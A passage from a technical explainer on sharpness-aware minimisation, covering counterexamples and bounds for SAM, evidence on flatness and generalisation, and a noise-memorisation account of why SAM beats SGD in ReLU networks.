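Another weakness of practical SAM is that it uses the gradient at the current weights to find its perturbation. For example, a loss with one weight might be zero up to w = 0.5 and equal ½(w − 0.5)² beyond it. Starting from 0.6 with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, SAM moves left until it first crosses 0.5, and stops between 0.495 and 0.5. The gradient there is zero, so SAM has no uphill direction in which to perturb the weight. R0 is at least 0.0045 there but zero anywhere below 0.4, so exact minimisation of the SAM objective would keep moving away from the edge. Schliserman and colleagues proved that SAM can stop at a sharp minimum in this way even when a perfectly flat one exists. They also proved, using another construction, that SAM can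 have a high population loss.

They also proved upper bounds on SAM's population loss. With n training examples, n steps and a suitable learning rate, the loss is at most of order 1/n + ρ²n for a fixed smoothness. The first term is the rate for ordinary gradient descent. The second term is larger unless ρ is at most about 1/n, which for 50,000 examples is 0.00002, far below the values people use.

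These are worst cases, with losses, data and training settings chosen to make the algorithms fail. The constructions also need an enormous number of weights, more than 10³⁰ in the first one with only 100 training examples. Schliserman and colleagues do not suggest that SAM usually generalises worse than SGD. Their proofs rule out any general guarantee that a flat minimum generalises well, even for smooth convex losses, so an explanation of SAM's success must also use some property of real networks or real data.

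### Where flatness does help

Despite the counterexamples, there is still evidence in favour of flatness. Sharpness measures did best among the 40 measures that Jiang and colleagues compared, and adaptive sharpness reached a rank correlation of 0.636 in Kwon and colleagues' tests. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts that sharp minima can generalise well in constructed examples, but argues that sharpness and test error are strongly linked for the losses found in practice, and reports a high correlation in its own experiments.

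Wen and colleagues also prove that flatness leads to generalisation in networks without biases, and cite similar proofs for simplified linear models. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness after removing a network's symmetries, and proves links from it to stability, smooth dependence on the input and generalisation. This answers Dinh and colleagues' objection for the networks it covers, because rescaling no longer changes the measure.

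The link between flatness and generalisation seems to depend on which networks one compares. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a strong correlation between flatness and a small generalisation gap among networks trained without regularisation, but none among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. This makes flatness more useful for comparing similar networks than for comparing different training methods. Even if the correlation were strong, SAM might improve test results by changing what a network learns, with lower curvature as a side effect.

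### Learning less noise

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, explain SAM's advantage using a two-class problem loosely modelled on images. Each input has P patches. One patch contains a signal, μ or −μ depending on the class, and the others contain random noise ξ with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A small fraction of the labels is wrong. They train only the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network with ReLUs.

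The network can fit the training set by learning the signal, which works on new examples, or by memorising each example's noise, which doesn't. Chen and colleagues proved that for SGD the outcome depends on the strength of the signal. Up to constants, SGD gets close to the lowest possible test error if

n‖μ‖⁴ > d · P⁴σ⁴

If the left side is smaller by a constant factor, the error is at least 10 percentage points above the proportion of wrong labels. Raising d 16-fold therefore doubles the signal strength that SGD needs. SAM needs a signal strength of only about Pσ, almost regardless of d.

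SAM does better because its perturbation switches off the units that would memorise noise. Suppose a unit is active on the noise ξ in a training example of its own class. An SGD step moves the unit's weights w towards ξ, so the unit responds more strongly to that noise next time. SAM first moves the weights uphill, away from ξ. If this makes w · ξ negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the noise contributes nothing to the second gradient, so the unit does not memorise it.

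The perturbation affects the response to the signal much less than the response to the noise because the signal is much shorter. With d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the noise vector ξ has length about 100. If w · ξ is 0.1, perturbing w by a length of 0.002 in the direction opposite to ξ lowers w · ξ to −0.1 and switches the unit off. The same perturbation changes the response to a signal of length 5 by at most 0.01.

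Chen and colleagues argue that explanations based on curvature are insufficient for ReLU networks, because a small change in the weights can switch a unit on or off and change the gradient abruptly. Their account does not use the Hessian. They tested it on artificial data with 20 training examples, 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions and a range of signal strengths. The results supported the account, as did experiments on real data.

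The theorem assumes one clean signal, random noise, very small starting weights and a particular choice of ρ. It also assumes that training uses SAM first, to prevent early memorisation of noise, and then SGD. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, that order lost much of SAM's benefit, while a few epochs of SAM at the end gave nearly all of it. Preventing early memorisation can't explain that result, but it fits better with what happens in training on wrong labels, where SAM's advantage appears well before the loss settles.

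Learning less noise could itself make a network flatter. By the trace formula above, a network is flatter when its outputs on the training examples are less sensitive to its weights, and a unit that is switched off adds nothing to that sensitivity. The vision transformers trained with SAM had fewer active neurons in their early layers and a smoother loss. SAM also changes the solution of the diagonal linear network by favouring sparser coefficients, an explanation that doesn't rely on flatness. In both accounts, a researcher who measured only curvature and test error might see them fall together and wrongly conclude that one caused the other.
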